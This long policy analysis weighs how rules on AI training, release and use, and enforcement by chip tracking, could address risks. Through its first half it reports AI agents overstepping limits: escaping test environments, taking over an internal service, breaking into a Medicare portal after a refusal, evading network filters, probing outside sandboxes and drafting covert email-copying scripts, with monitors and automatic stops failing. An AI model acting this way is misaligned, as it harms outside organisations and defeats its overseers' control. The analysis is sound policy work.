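A rule on how companies conduct training and testing would have had more chances to work. Agents left notes for one another during training runs in early May. By 26 May some had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over an internal service. It took the service offline, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed cyber tests two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

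A law could require a developer to stop when agents escape their test environment, and to get an outsider's agreement before restarting. The events of 26 May could have triggered such a duty six weeks before the attack, but someone at OpenAI would first have had to recognise them as an escape. Even in July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand what the agents' message board meant. Outside evaluators with access to the transcripts might have done better. The Decoder reports that METR has since asked for investigations that trace such behaviour to particular reinforcement learning runs, and a law could require them.

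Courts can act only after the fact. Volný's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*, an article on a Czech news site, reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company knew its safeguards were deficient and continued testing anyway. OpenAI disputes this. If the state wins, developers will have a stronger reason to stop at the first warning.

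### Accidents in tests that regulators might require

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor that supplied the test environment.

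The models therefore mistook real systems for part of the exercise. One of them, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. That description fits most of the runs, but it fits the four by Claude Opus 4.7 less well, because in all four the model recognised that its target was real and carried on. Anthropic's newest model stopped when it recognised this, though three incidents are too few to establish a trend.

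Limits on compute would not have fixed a misconfigured network. A law that requires more testing could cause more accidents of this kind, because testers often remove safeguards to see what a model can do. Such a law would need security standards for test environments that bind contractors as well as developers.

Government testers face the same difficulty. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorized actions during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had given it live internet access. The model registered accounts with outside providers and made a server in the test environment reachable from the public internet. The server held attack code, but the setup did not work, and OpenAI found no evidence that anyone outside had contacted the server.

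### Agents that need the internet

Some tasks require web access, so isolation cannot be a complete solution. In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending could not get some of the data it sought from an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, so it broke in and retrieved non-public files. The agent was an unreleased model under evaluation, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patient records, and that Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

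The delay in reporting the breach was worse. OpenAI had documented it by 12 August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox meant for tips from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* adds that the news took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office. At a parliamentary hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, accepted that Australia might never have discovered the breach without that email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

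A reporting duty would have shortened the delay but would not have prevented the breach. To prevent it, OpenAI would have needed a model that accepted a refusal, or monitoring that halted the agent when it tried to get around one. A regulator could require such monitoring as a condition of running these agents. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a model will accept refusals, so a rule requiring that guarantee would amount to a ban on testing agents online.

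The Medicare breach was one of many. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of security incidents involving its agents. In September, it disclosed six incidents under a new voluntary framework (Forlini (2026), *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). A month later, it disclosed four more, including two that it rated critical but had not found or disclosed for months (Forlini (2026), *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). These counts are weak evidence of which company is the most dangerous, because OpenAI has searched its records on a very large scale and a developer that never searches will have no incidents to disclose.

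### An escape during training

On 20 September an OpenAI agent got around its internet restrictions during a training run. Its task was to identify the author of a blog post using a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, the agent found a gap in the network filtering and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

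The first assumption was false. Monitoring raised an alert, but the run did not stop automatically as expected. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. The agent had done almost no harm, and OpenAI then paused other work with its most capable models.

Of the four incidents, this is the one that a rule on training runs would most clearly cover. But a rule that only required a safety case would not have prevented it, because OpenAI had written one. An inspector who attacked the network controls before the run might have found the gap. A requirement to demonstrate a working automatic stop would have limited the damage, and the AI Kill Switch Act's shutdown duty might be read to include such a requirement. According to OpenAI, the reward signal already penalised the behaviour, so better rewards alone would not have been enough either.

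### How far the incidents support a cap

Release rules would not have covered any of the four incidents. Containment standards, outside inspection and duties to stop would each have helped with some of them. A compute threshold would have prevented them only if it had also banned models that companies already sell.

The same weakness appears when staff use a model inside the company. OpenAI describes a long-running internal model that, when it met a restriction, often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside its sandbox, the isolated computer on which it worked. Earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user. In another case, disclosed on 18 November, an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that case, along with the view of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist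 at Berkeley, that significant loss of control is already happening. It also gives a United Nations scientific panel's definition of the term as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. By that definition the July attack is a borderline case, because OpenAI could stop its agents once it knew about them, but for more than a week it did not know.

Those who favour a cap or a ban are concerned about systems that people could not stop even after noticing a problem. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, Amodei predicted in September that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is a forecast by the head of one company, and nothing so far confirms it. If he is right, containment standards would be a poor defence, because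 a sufficiently capable model would find a gap that inspectors had missed. The only dependable protection would then be not to train the model, or to train it later with better controls. How strongly people favour caps over conditions therefore depends largely on whether they expect containment to keep up with capability.

### Misuse

Developers can make it harder for criminals to misuse a model by refusing dangerous requests, monitoring accounts or reserving some capabilities for customers they have checked. A limit on training prevents misuse by withholding dangerous capabilities from everyone, including people who would use them to defend against attacks.

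Restricting access can also hinder defenders, as it did after the Hugging Face attack. When the company's staff tried to investigate with commercial AI models, the providers' safeguards could not distinguish them from attackers. The staff instead used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own hardware to reconstruct about 17,600 logged events, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its list of trusted users. Providers can correct access rules for individual customers in this way, unlike a cap on training runs.

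Restrictions on access to a model stop working when somebody publishes an equally capable one. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, put the gap at four to eight months. Both figures describe general ability, so the delay for a particular dangerous skill may be longer or shorter. GLM 5.3's cheap attacks on Firefox suggest that the gap in cyber skills is not wide.

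AISI's report also shows that models' cyber skills have grown quickly. At the start of 2024, models completed apprentice-level security tasks about a tenth of the time, and by 2025 about half the time. In 2025 AISI also tested the first model that could complete tasks normally requiring more than ten years of experience. The agents that attacked Hugging Face have since shown considerably more skill, against real defences.

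If a dangerous skill needs 10^27 FLOP today and governments cap training at 10^26, developers could reach it under the cap in roughly seven months to two years, based on published estimates of how fast methods improve. Without a cap, a company might train the model now and restrict access to it. That restriction would be effective until an open-weight developer caught up, perhaps three months to a year later. The cap would gain more time on most of these assumptions, but nobody would have the model in the meantime. A ban on publishing dangerous weights would make access limits effective for longer without stopping the training run, provided that developers in other countries followed it.

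The evidence on biological weapons is weaker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic material. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. The main endpoint was completing the core tasks, which 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet-only group did.

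These percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, even a doubling of the success rate would probably have gone undetected. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but the differences were not statistically significant. The safest conclusion is that mid-2025 models did not turn many beginners into competent virologists in the weeks the trial lasted, and that practical laboratory skill was a real obstacle.

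The trial does not show whether the much more capable models of late 2026 would help a novice past that obstacle, or whether models would help trained scientists, who already have the practical skill and may lack only specialist knowledge. Anthropic's statement that an unsafeguarded Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers is about such people. The trial is also dated as evidence against licensing in 2026, because developers have since replaced the models it used. Supporters of licensing who cite newer written tests still have to show that good answers lead to success in a laboratory.

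If laboratory work remains the main obstacle, governments can also act there, for instance by requiring companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers. Screening works whichever model the attacker uses, including a small biological design tool that no general compute threshold would cover.

### Theft of weights

Rules on training runs reduce model theft mainly when they require security, as California's law does by making large developers explain how they protect unreleased weights. A thief needs a finished or partly trained model and a way into the company's network. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND study by Nevo and colleagues, identified 38 ways to attack model weights. Most involve ordinary weaknesses in computers, staff and suppliers, which do not depend on how much compute a run used. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to part of the company's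 own cloud infrastructure. A foreign intelligence service with the same access would have been well placed to look for models.

A pause on training larger models could make stealing existing ones more rewarding. While developers keep training larger models, a stolen model soon falls behind. During a pause, it stays among the best, and a state that ignores the pause can build on it. Fewer companies would have new models worth stealing, but each theft would matter more. Any pause would therefore need strict protection for existing model weights.

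### Power, jobs and everyday harm

Rules on training runs can increase or reduce concentration of power. A cap that binds every developer prevents one company or state from getting far ahead through scale alone. An expensive licence protects the five companies with the most compute from new competitors. A pause in one country gives other countries an advantage. None of these rules restricts what the owner of a powerful model may do with it. A company could meet every safety standard and still use a well-behaved model to gain political influence. If companies had to disclose internal use, outsiders would at least know that such a model exists.

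Job losses begin when employers adopt AI, and much of that adoption will use models already released. If training stopped tomorrow, firms would keep building products around those models for years. A speed limit on training could still help by spreading later changes over a longer period, giving workers time to retrain and governments time to adjust taxes and benefits. A safety test would make little difference, because a model that passes can still replace workers such as accountants.

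Everyday harms depend even less on the size of the run. A model far below every threshold can reject job applicants unfairly or give bad medical advice. The developer's choice of training data affects these failures, so a rule about data can help. But the employer or hospital decides whether a person checks the model's output, and a rule on hiring or medical practice applies to that decision directly.

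### The argument for acting at deployment

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would apply this reasoning to most AI risks. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will transform society over decades, much as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to adopt a new method even after it works in a laboratory. That leaves time to find and correct problems. They also distinguish capability from power, arguing that an intelligent system can do great damage only if people connect it to important machinery or let it act unsupervised, and that society can regulate those decisions.

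Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that developers can build a model that nobody can misuse. A model asked to write a marketing email lacks the information to tell whether the sender is a business or a fraudster. An email provider is better placed to stop the fraud because it can look for suspicious links and senders. For these reasons they prefer resilience, which means strengthening society's defences so that it can withstand attacks and recover. They oppose limiting advanced AI to a few licensed developers. They argue that such limits become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, and that dependence on a few companies leaves everyone exposed if one fails.

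Events since then have tested the claim that risk arises mainly at deployment. The prototype that led the July attack had no customers, and OpenAI had not put it in charge of anything important. It gained access to another company's servers by finding previously unknown flaws. This counts against a sharp line between capability and power, because an agent that is good enough at hacking can acquire power that no one gave it.

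Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that ordinary security failed. OpenAI gave many agents the same password to an internal service and let testing continue after an alert. Hugging Face closed the security holes and recovered, as a resilient organization should. They could also cite OpenAI's own tests, in which the models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when run with the instructions and software that surround its commercial products. But OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and nobody had applied those protections in the setting where the attack occurred. If "deployment" includes tests and training runs that connect agents to real networks, their argument supports regulating how companies conduct training, though still not the size of training runs.

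Other critics dispute that adoption will be slow. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reply that people already use chatbots at work without waiting for their institutions' approval. They also expect AI systems to speed up AI research inside the companies that build them, where none of the usual obstacles to adoption apply. Resilience works best against harms that society can survive and learn from, but a severe engineered pandemic could do irreversible damage before anyone had adjusted the defences.

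The two sides disagree less about what would follow from much stronger AI. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written with members of the AI Futures Project, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the results would not be normal if developers built and deployed a system with fully general human-level abilities within the next decade, but they think this is unlikely. Their case for leaving training runs alone is therefore strongest for risks from the ordinary use of today's models, while for loss of control it depends on that forecast.

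### Risks against instruments

In the table, a training rule means any limit or condition on the run and the tests that accompany it. A release rule governs whether a developer may offer a model to customers or publish its weights. A use rule governs what people and organisations may do with a model, and a technical fix is a change to the model or to the systems around it. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence above and on the assumption that developers obey the rules.

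| Risk | Training rule | Release rule | Use rule | Technical fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control before release | Strong: containment and stop duties apply where the harm begins | None: the harm comes first | Partial: helps only if it covers the developer's own staff | Partial: monitoring catches many escapes, but the automatic stop failed in September |
| Loss of control after release | Partial: delay gives researchers time to study the model | Partial: tests can reveal bad behaviour, though some models recognise a test | Partial: can keep agents away from critical systems | Partial: product safeguards worked well in OpenAI's preliminary tests |
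| Misuse | Partial: delays dangerous skills, for defenders too | Strong: can keep dangerous weights private until another developer publishes an equal model | Partial: customer checks stop some attackers and hinder some defenders | Partial: refusals and software patches help, but users can strip safeguards from open weights |
| Theft of weights | Partial: helps through security conditions, while a pause makes theft more rewarding | None: thieves can take unreleased models | None: thieves ignore it | Strong: better computer security addresses the theft itself |
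| Concentration of power | Partial: a universal cap limits any one lead, but licences can protect the leaders | None: an owner can use the model internally | Partial: can forbid abuses, if the powerful obey | None: a perfectly obedient model still serves its owner |
| Job loss | Partial: slower progress gives workers time | None: a safe model can still replace workers | Partial: labour law can soften or slow the change | None: more reliable models may replace more people |
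| Everyday harms | None: small models below any threshold cause them too | Partial: tests catch some bias and error | Strong: applies to the decision that affects the person | Partial: reduces errors but not careless reliance |

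## Can limits on training be enforced?

The ratings above assume that developers obey the rules. To check that they do, a regulator has to verify both that developers truthfully report the size of their declared runs and that nobody carries out a large undeclared run. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, makes this distinction. A regulator can check a declared run by examining a known company. To rule out undeclared runs, it has to know who holds the world's AI chips, including chips in countries where it has no authority.

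### Checking a declared run

An auditor can start by having the developer calculate its training compute in two ways. One uses a rule of thumb based on the number of parameters and training tokens. The other multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the running time and the utilisation (the share of top speed the chips achieved). Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and Erben and colleagues give a gap of more than tenfold as an example of an implausible difference. This is a loose test because the European and Californian thresholds are themselves only tenfold apart. The auditor could add a third estimate based on electricity use. The Commission can already request the documents needed for these estimates, but every figure comes from the developer, which could carefully falsify them so that the estimates agree.

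Cloud providers' billing records are harder for a developer to falsify because another company keeps them. Suppose Northmere, the invented company with a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, declares only 8 × 10^25 to stay below California's threshold. Its provider's records show that it rented 77,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 100 days, enough for about 2 × 10^26 FLOP at ordinary efficiency. Northmere can plausibly reply that it used the rest of that computing for experiments, so the records set only an upper limit on the size of the run. To determine the actual size, the regulator needs more detailed data, such as whether the chips worked as a single cluster throughout.

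Software can help enforce limits on training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that classifiers have recognised AI training from power and network data with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested them on customers who disguise their work. The power and network records are also less independent when the cloud provider and the developer belong to the same company. About three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need other governments' help.

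Inspectors can already visit a data centre, count the chips and compare the count with the declaration. They could also check the training run itself, but the methods for this still need research. Under one proposal, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model's parameters and records which data it used between copies. An inspector picks a stretch of the run, repeats it and compares the result with the next saved copy. This requires the developer's data and code, so rival states would probably need a neutral cluster that both trust.

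Employees may know about a false report or a secret training run, and can expose either. EU whistleblower law and California's SB 53 already give them some protection. Relying on whistleblowers is cheap and requires no new technology, but someone has to be willing to speak, which is less likely in a small team or a military programme.

### How many chips a hidden run needs

To decide which clusters to track, an enforcer can turn the chip-based estimate around:

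time = training compute / (number of chips × top speed × utilisation)

If an H100 performs 10^15 FLOP/s at top speed and a developer achieves 30% of this, which is within Denain and Wu's range, a monitored cluster of 10,000 chips performs 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.3 = 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. It reaches 10^24 FLOP in just under four days and 10^26 FLOP in a little over a year.

| H100 chips in the cluster | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
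|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 years | 106 years |
| 1,000 | 39 days | 10.6 years |
| 10,000 | 3.9 days | 1.1 years |
| 100,000 | 9 hours | 39 days |

A violator willing to train for a year would need about 10,600 chips to break a cap of 10^26 FLOP, or about 106 to break a cap of 10^24. Training for two years would halve those numbers, and getting more speed from each chip would reduce them further, so the enforcer has to track much smaller clusters. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, which sets a cap of 10^24, would require monitoring of clusters larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s. A cluster of that size would take more than six years to reach the cap.

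President Biden's revoked order set a much higher limit, requiring companies to report clusters that could exceed 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 100,000 H100s at the speed assumed here. A cluster just below that size could perform 10^26 operations, the order's threshold for reporting a training run, in about 39 days. So the government could not have relied on its list of clusters to catch a developer that failed to report such a run.

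### Finding undeclared chips

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping violations at monitored sites, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding the chips that remain unmonitored. They conclude that as the limit on compute is lowered, the search for hidden chips fails first, because a smaller cluster looks more like an ordinary building.

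A site with 10,000 H100s stands out in satellite images because it draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, yet could occupy only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, just 3% of commercial buildings outside the largest size class have a cooling tower. Smaller sites are harder to identify. The cooling units for 1,000 chips resemble those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with an ordinary air-conditioning unit. One automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all those below.

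Electricity records also make large clusters easier to detect than small ones. A utility can see a constant load of 10 megawatts, although smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have such loads too. A cluster of 100 chips draws about 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary business customers each have a similar load. Unlike satellite imaging, which can be done without permission, access to electricity records requires cooperation from the utility and usually from its government.

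Together with the cluster calculation, these figures suggest that a high cap would be easier to enforce than a low one. The smallest cluster that could break a 10^26 cap within a year is about the smallest that satellites reliably reveal. A cluster about a hundred times smaller could break a 10^24 cap in the same time, and it would have no distinctive appearance. Reliable detection of even the larger cluster assumes that nobody is hiding it. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they consider the largest of these difficult to hide. Their figure for satellites comes from a single study using public images, and intelligence agencies may do better.

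Sales records are another way to trace chips to their owners. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Much of the rest could probably be traced with more work, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips would still be unaccounted for. If each were as fast as an H100, together they could perform about 10^28 FLOP in a year, more than the largest known training run used. Most are probably scattered among many small owners, but a register that begins with new chips would still leave a large gap.

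New chips are much easier to track. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips require. A state cannot currently build a secret factory that does the same work. Governments could therefore register every chip as it leaves the factory and, in an emergency, halt production.

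### Controls built into the chips

A chip could also report on itself, most simply by confirming roughly where it is. Trusted servers send the chip a coded message and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. These checks would reveal a chip that has left the country where its buyer registered it. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

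Metering would go further by counting each chip's operations and, in some designs, stopping the chip when it used up its allowance. H100s already count operations, but their owners can tamper with the counters. Secure versions would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread. If better methods keep cutting the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year, it will have fallen at least 400-fold by the time secure versions are widespread. Older chips would still lack the new controls.

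A company that wants to save on licence fees would mostly attack the software, which manufacturers know how to protect. A state could open chips in a laboratory and alter their circuits, but it could hardly do that to thousands of them. It is more likely to insert a secret weakness during design or manufacture. The taxonomy therefore recommends aiming for chips on which tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find. Even then, few governments will want chips that a foreign power can switch off.

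The table compares the main methods. The readiness ratings mostly follow the taxonomy, and the column on intrusiveness is a judgement.

| Method | What it can reveal | Intrusiveness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's reports and audits | Declared figures that contradict one another | Low | Ready |
| Whistleblowers | False reports and secret runs that staff know about | Low for the company, but risky for the employee | Ready where the law protects them |
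| Cloud-provider records | The most compute a customer could have used | Moderate; no access to code or data | Ready for cooperative customers |
| Chip registers | Who owns each new chip and where it should be | Moderate | Needs engineering work |
| Export licences | Sales to forbidden buyers, if exporters tell the truth | Moderate | In use, but smugglers evade them |
| Inspection of data centres | Which chips are present and whether they match the declaration | High | Ready, but needs many inspectors |
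| Satellite images and power records | Undeclared sites above about 10 megawatts | Low for satellites, moderate for power records | Ready for large sites |
| Location checks on chips | Chips that have moved | Moderate | Needs engineering work |
| Metering and off-switches | How much each chip computes | High | Needs research, then years of replacement |

### Training spread across many sites

Satellites and inspections work best when a training run takes place in one building, but developers can divide a run among several data centres that exchange model updates. Soon after OpenAI released o1 in 2024, Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* warned that this could defeat rules that identify customers by how much compute they rent at one facility. A customer who knows the limit can stay below it at each facility.

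*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have since trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Meta's largest Llama 3 model has about 40 times as many parameters, and it is unclear whether the method can keep up with frontier models. Large developers want it to improve for ordinary commercial reasons, since it lets them use several data centres when no single site has enough power.

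Dividing a run across sites does not reduce the number of chips the developer needs. A year-long run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 10,600 H100s. Spread over unmonitored clusters of 16 chips, it would occupy more than 660 sites, which would be difficult to organise secretly. A year-long run of 10^24 FLOP would need only seven sites. Registers and purchase records still work in these cases, because somebody had to obtain the chips.

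*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) proposes several responses. Governments could limit the total memory of an unmonitored cluster, which would make it harder to train a large model there. They could also lower the size at which monitoring begins, although many more owners would then be monitored. Internet providers could look for traffic that suggests distributed training, and intelligence agencies could investigate suspected operations. Barnett accepts that competent adversaries might evade the traffic checks.

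### Could governments lose the option?

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to AI development. His paper argues more narrowly that governments may one day decide it is too dangerous to continue, and that by then they may be unable to restrain it. He recommends that even people who see no reason for restraint yet should act now to preserve the option.

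He reasons that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a cluster of only a few can run it. To prevent the training, an enforcer therefore has to watch large clusters. If a dangerous model already exists, the enforcer must also watch any small cluster that could run it. Deleting the model does not solve this, because nobody can prove to a rival that no copies remain. Training creates many copies, and the weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a small disk.

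The option of enforcing limits on training can disappear gradually through changes that compound each other. Better methods reduce the number of chips needed to train a forbidden model, and as chips spread, more people own enough of them to do it. Barnett considers better methods and the creation of a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make others forget a discovery or recover every copy of a model. The spread of chips would be difficult to reverse, while a government's refusal to accept inspections could change with its leaders.

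If a dangerous model needs 10^26 FLOP today and the requirement falls threefold a year, the smallest cluster that regulators must track shrinks from 10,600 H100s to about 3,500 after one year and 1,200 after two. If the requirement falls 16-fold a year, the cluster shrinks to about 660 H100s after one year, which is far too small to spot by satellite.

Barnett proposes that governments locate existing chips, keep chip-making concentrated in a few places, and pay for research on monitoring. He would also encourage small users to rent chips in large data centres instead of buying them. He admits that nobody can say when it will become too late to enforce limits, since there is no agreed measure of how many untracked chips are too many. That uncertainty weakens the case for any particular deadline, but it is not a reason to wait, because several of the changes that make enforcement harder are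 permanent.

Hyperdimensional draws the opposite conclusion from much the same trends. It argues that if compute is becoming harder to control, trying to keep control may push AI development underground, as prohibition did with drugs. It says governments should instead build institutions that can cope with widespread access to powerful AI. Like Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for resilience, this offers little help if one model could cause an irreversible catastrophe, which is the case Barnett considers.

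### Chip supply as leverage

The United States already uses the concentration of chip-making to restrict China's access to advanced chips. These export controls test many of the methods a treaty would need, though they do not limit training itself.

Enforcement of US chip export controls has gone badly in some respects. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, allegedly helped supply restricted chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Commerce Department agents investigated the company for months before the case passed to the Justice Department. Commerce added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its trade blacklist only on 23 November 2026. Inspectors also have to look beyond the original buyer. *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote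 access* (Tom's Hardware) reports that restricted Nvidia B300 chips turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom.

Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to prevent this. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that will give a company based in China, or in another country under a US arms embargo, access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed assumed above, 750 chips perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, so a customer just under the limit would need about 16 months to repeat DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining.

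According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the limit also applies to linked data centres that share a workload. The rule therefore covers distributed training, but enforcing it depends on someone detecting the link. Exporters must obtain records of how a data centre checks its customers, including who ultimately owns them, and must treat missing information as a warning sign. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also requires licences for most advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion.

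The US restriction on remote access to advanced AI chips has an uncertain legal basis. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency that administers export controls, had advised that renting out computing power was not an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had also supported a bill giving it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. A company that loses business because of the restriction could cite both facts in court.

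The government has been willing to let China buy many of the chips it could withhold. By 11 May 2026, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues. None had shipped as of May, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of the H200, the model at the centre of the dispute. If all 880,000 were as fast as an H100, they could perform about 8 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, more than a thousand times what the new rule lets a Chinese company rent without a licence. Congress may tighten the policy through the annual defence bill. Nvidia now requires some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are.

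Tighter controls also give China a stronger reason to make its own chips. If it succeeds, the United States loses its leverage, and a chip register could no longer rely on a short list of factories. A treaty would need to cover China's factories too, and Beijing is unlikely to accept tracking from a country that uses it to keep chips out of China.

### The US–China dialogue

In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel to warn each other about incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the next meeting would take place by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reproduces both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the U.S. version refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese version to AI. In both,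 the governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits, but neither passage mentions inspections or limits on training.

On 10 November, before a summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. Shared testing methods could help each side judge the other's models, but they would not reveal a secret training run.

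Barnett suggests that the two governments also exchange the locations of their major data centres. Each could then check the other's list against satellite images without visiting the sites. Military sites would be harder to check, because each side would have to show that they contained no large clusters without revealing what they did contain. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. Unlike missiles, though, AI models can be copied onto a disk, and the limits on training them would have to be lowered every year.

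### Limits on recursive self-improvement

A company can use AI systems to do the research for their successors on the same chips that serve its customers. From outside, a data centre where a model does this research looks much like one where it answers customers' questions. Software can often distinguish training from inference, but both of these uses are inference, so the enforcer needs to know what the inference was for.

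Some outside evidence remains, because testing new research ideas takes a lot of compute. Regulators could therefore use cloud records to check compliance with a limit on total research compute. However, the limit would also restrict human researchers and would miss discoveries that need only small experiments.

Most of the evidence of compliance is inside the company. An auditor could read the records of what AI agents did, see who approved their changes to the training software, and interview staff. Amodei has proposed a wait before a new model helps build the next one. Enforcing it would require similar checks, including of the model's access logs, which show who used it and when. The company keeps those logs, so the auditor would also need evaluators on site or employees willing to report a breach. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would add disclosure and audit duties for self-improvement,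 according to Lau and colleagues.

Monitoring AI research could work within one country, where a regulator has legal authority over a handful of developers. Between rival states it would be far more intrusive than counting chips, because each would have to let the other examine its most valuable research. Barnett suggests tracking leading researchers and interviewing them regularly. Few people can do frontier research, so a government would struggle to recruit many of them into a secret programme without anyone noticing. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, a secret programme would need few recruits and be harder to detect, so Barnett wants governments to act before such systems exist.

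## What could such rules cost or make worse?

A rule that governments can enforce may still do more harm than good. Slowing AI could postpone cures and economic growth, or let a less careful rival take the lead. These harms come mainly from caps, bans and long pauses, since publishing a safety framework delays a developer very little. Almost any rule could also protect the largest companies from competition, give officials a power they use arbitrarily, or stay in force after it has stopped being useful.

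### Lives lost to delay

About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that a successful superintelligence could cure most of the diseases that kill them, so a world that never builds one is not safe either. He compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. If a 90-day wait postponed those cures by 90 days, up to 15 million more people could die.

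Bostrom, a philosopher, counts only the interests of people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would lower their death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a probability x of killing everyone, it raises their life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%, but that limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33%. A longer average lifespan also doesn't make a gamble acceptable, since few people would risk immediate death on a coin flip to double the years they have left.

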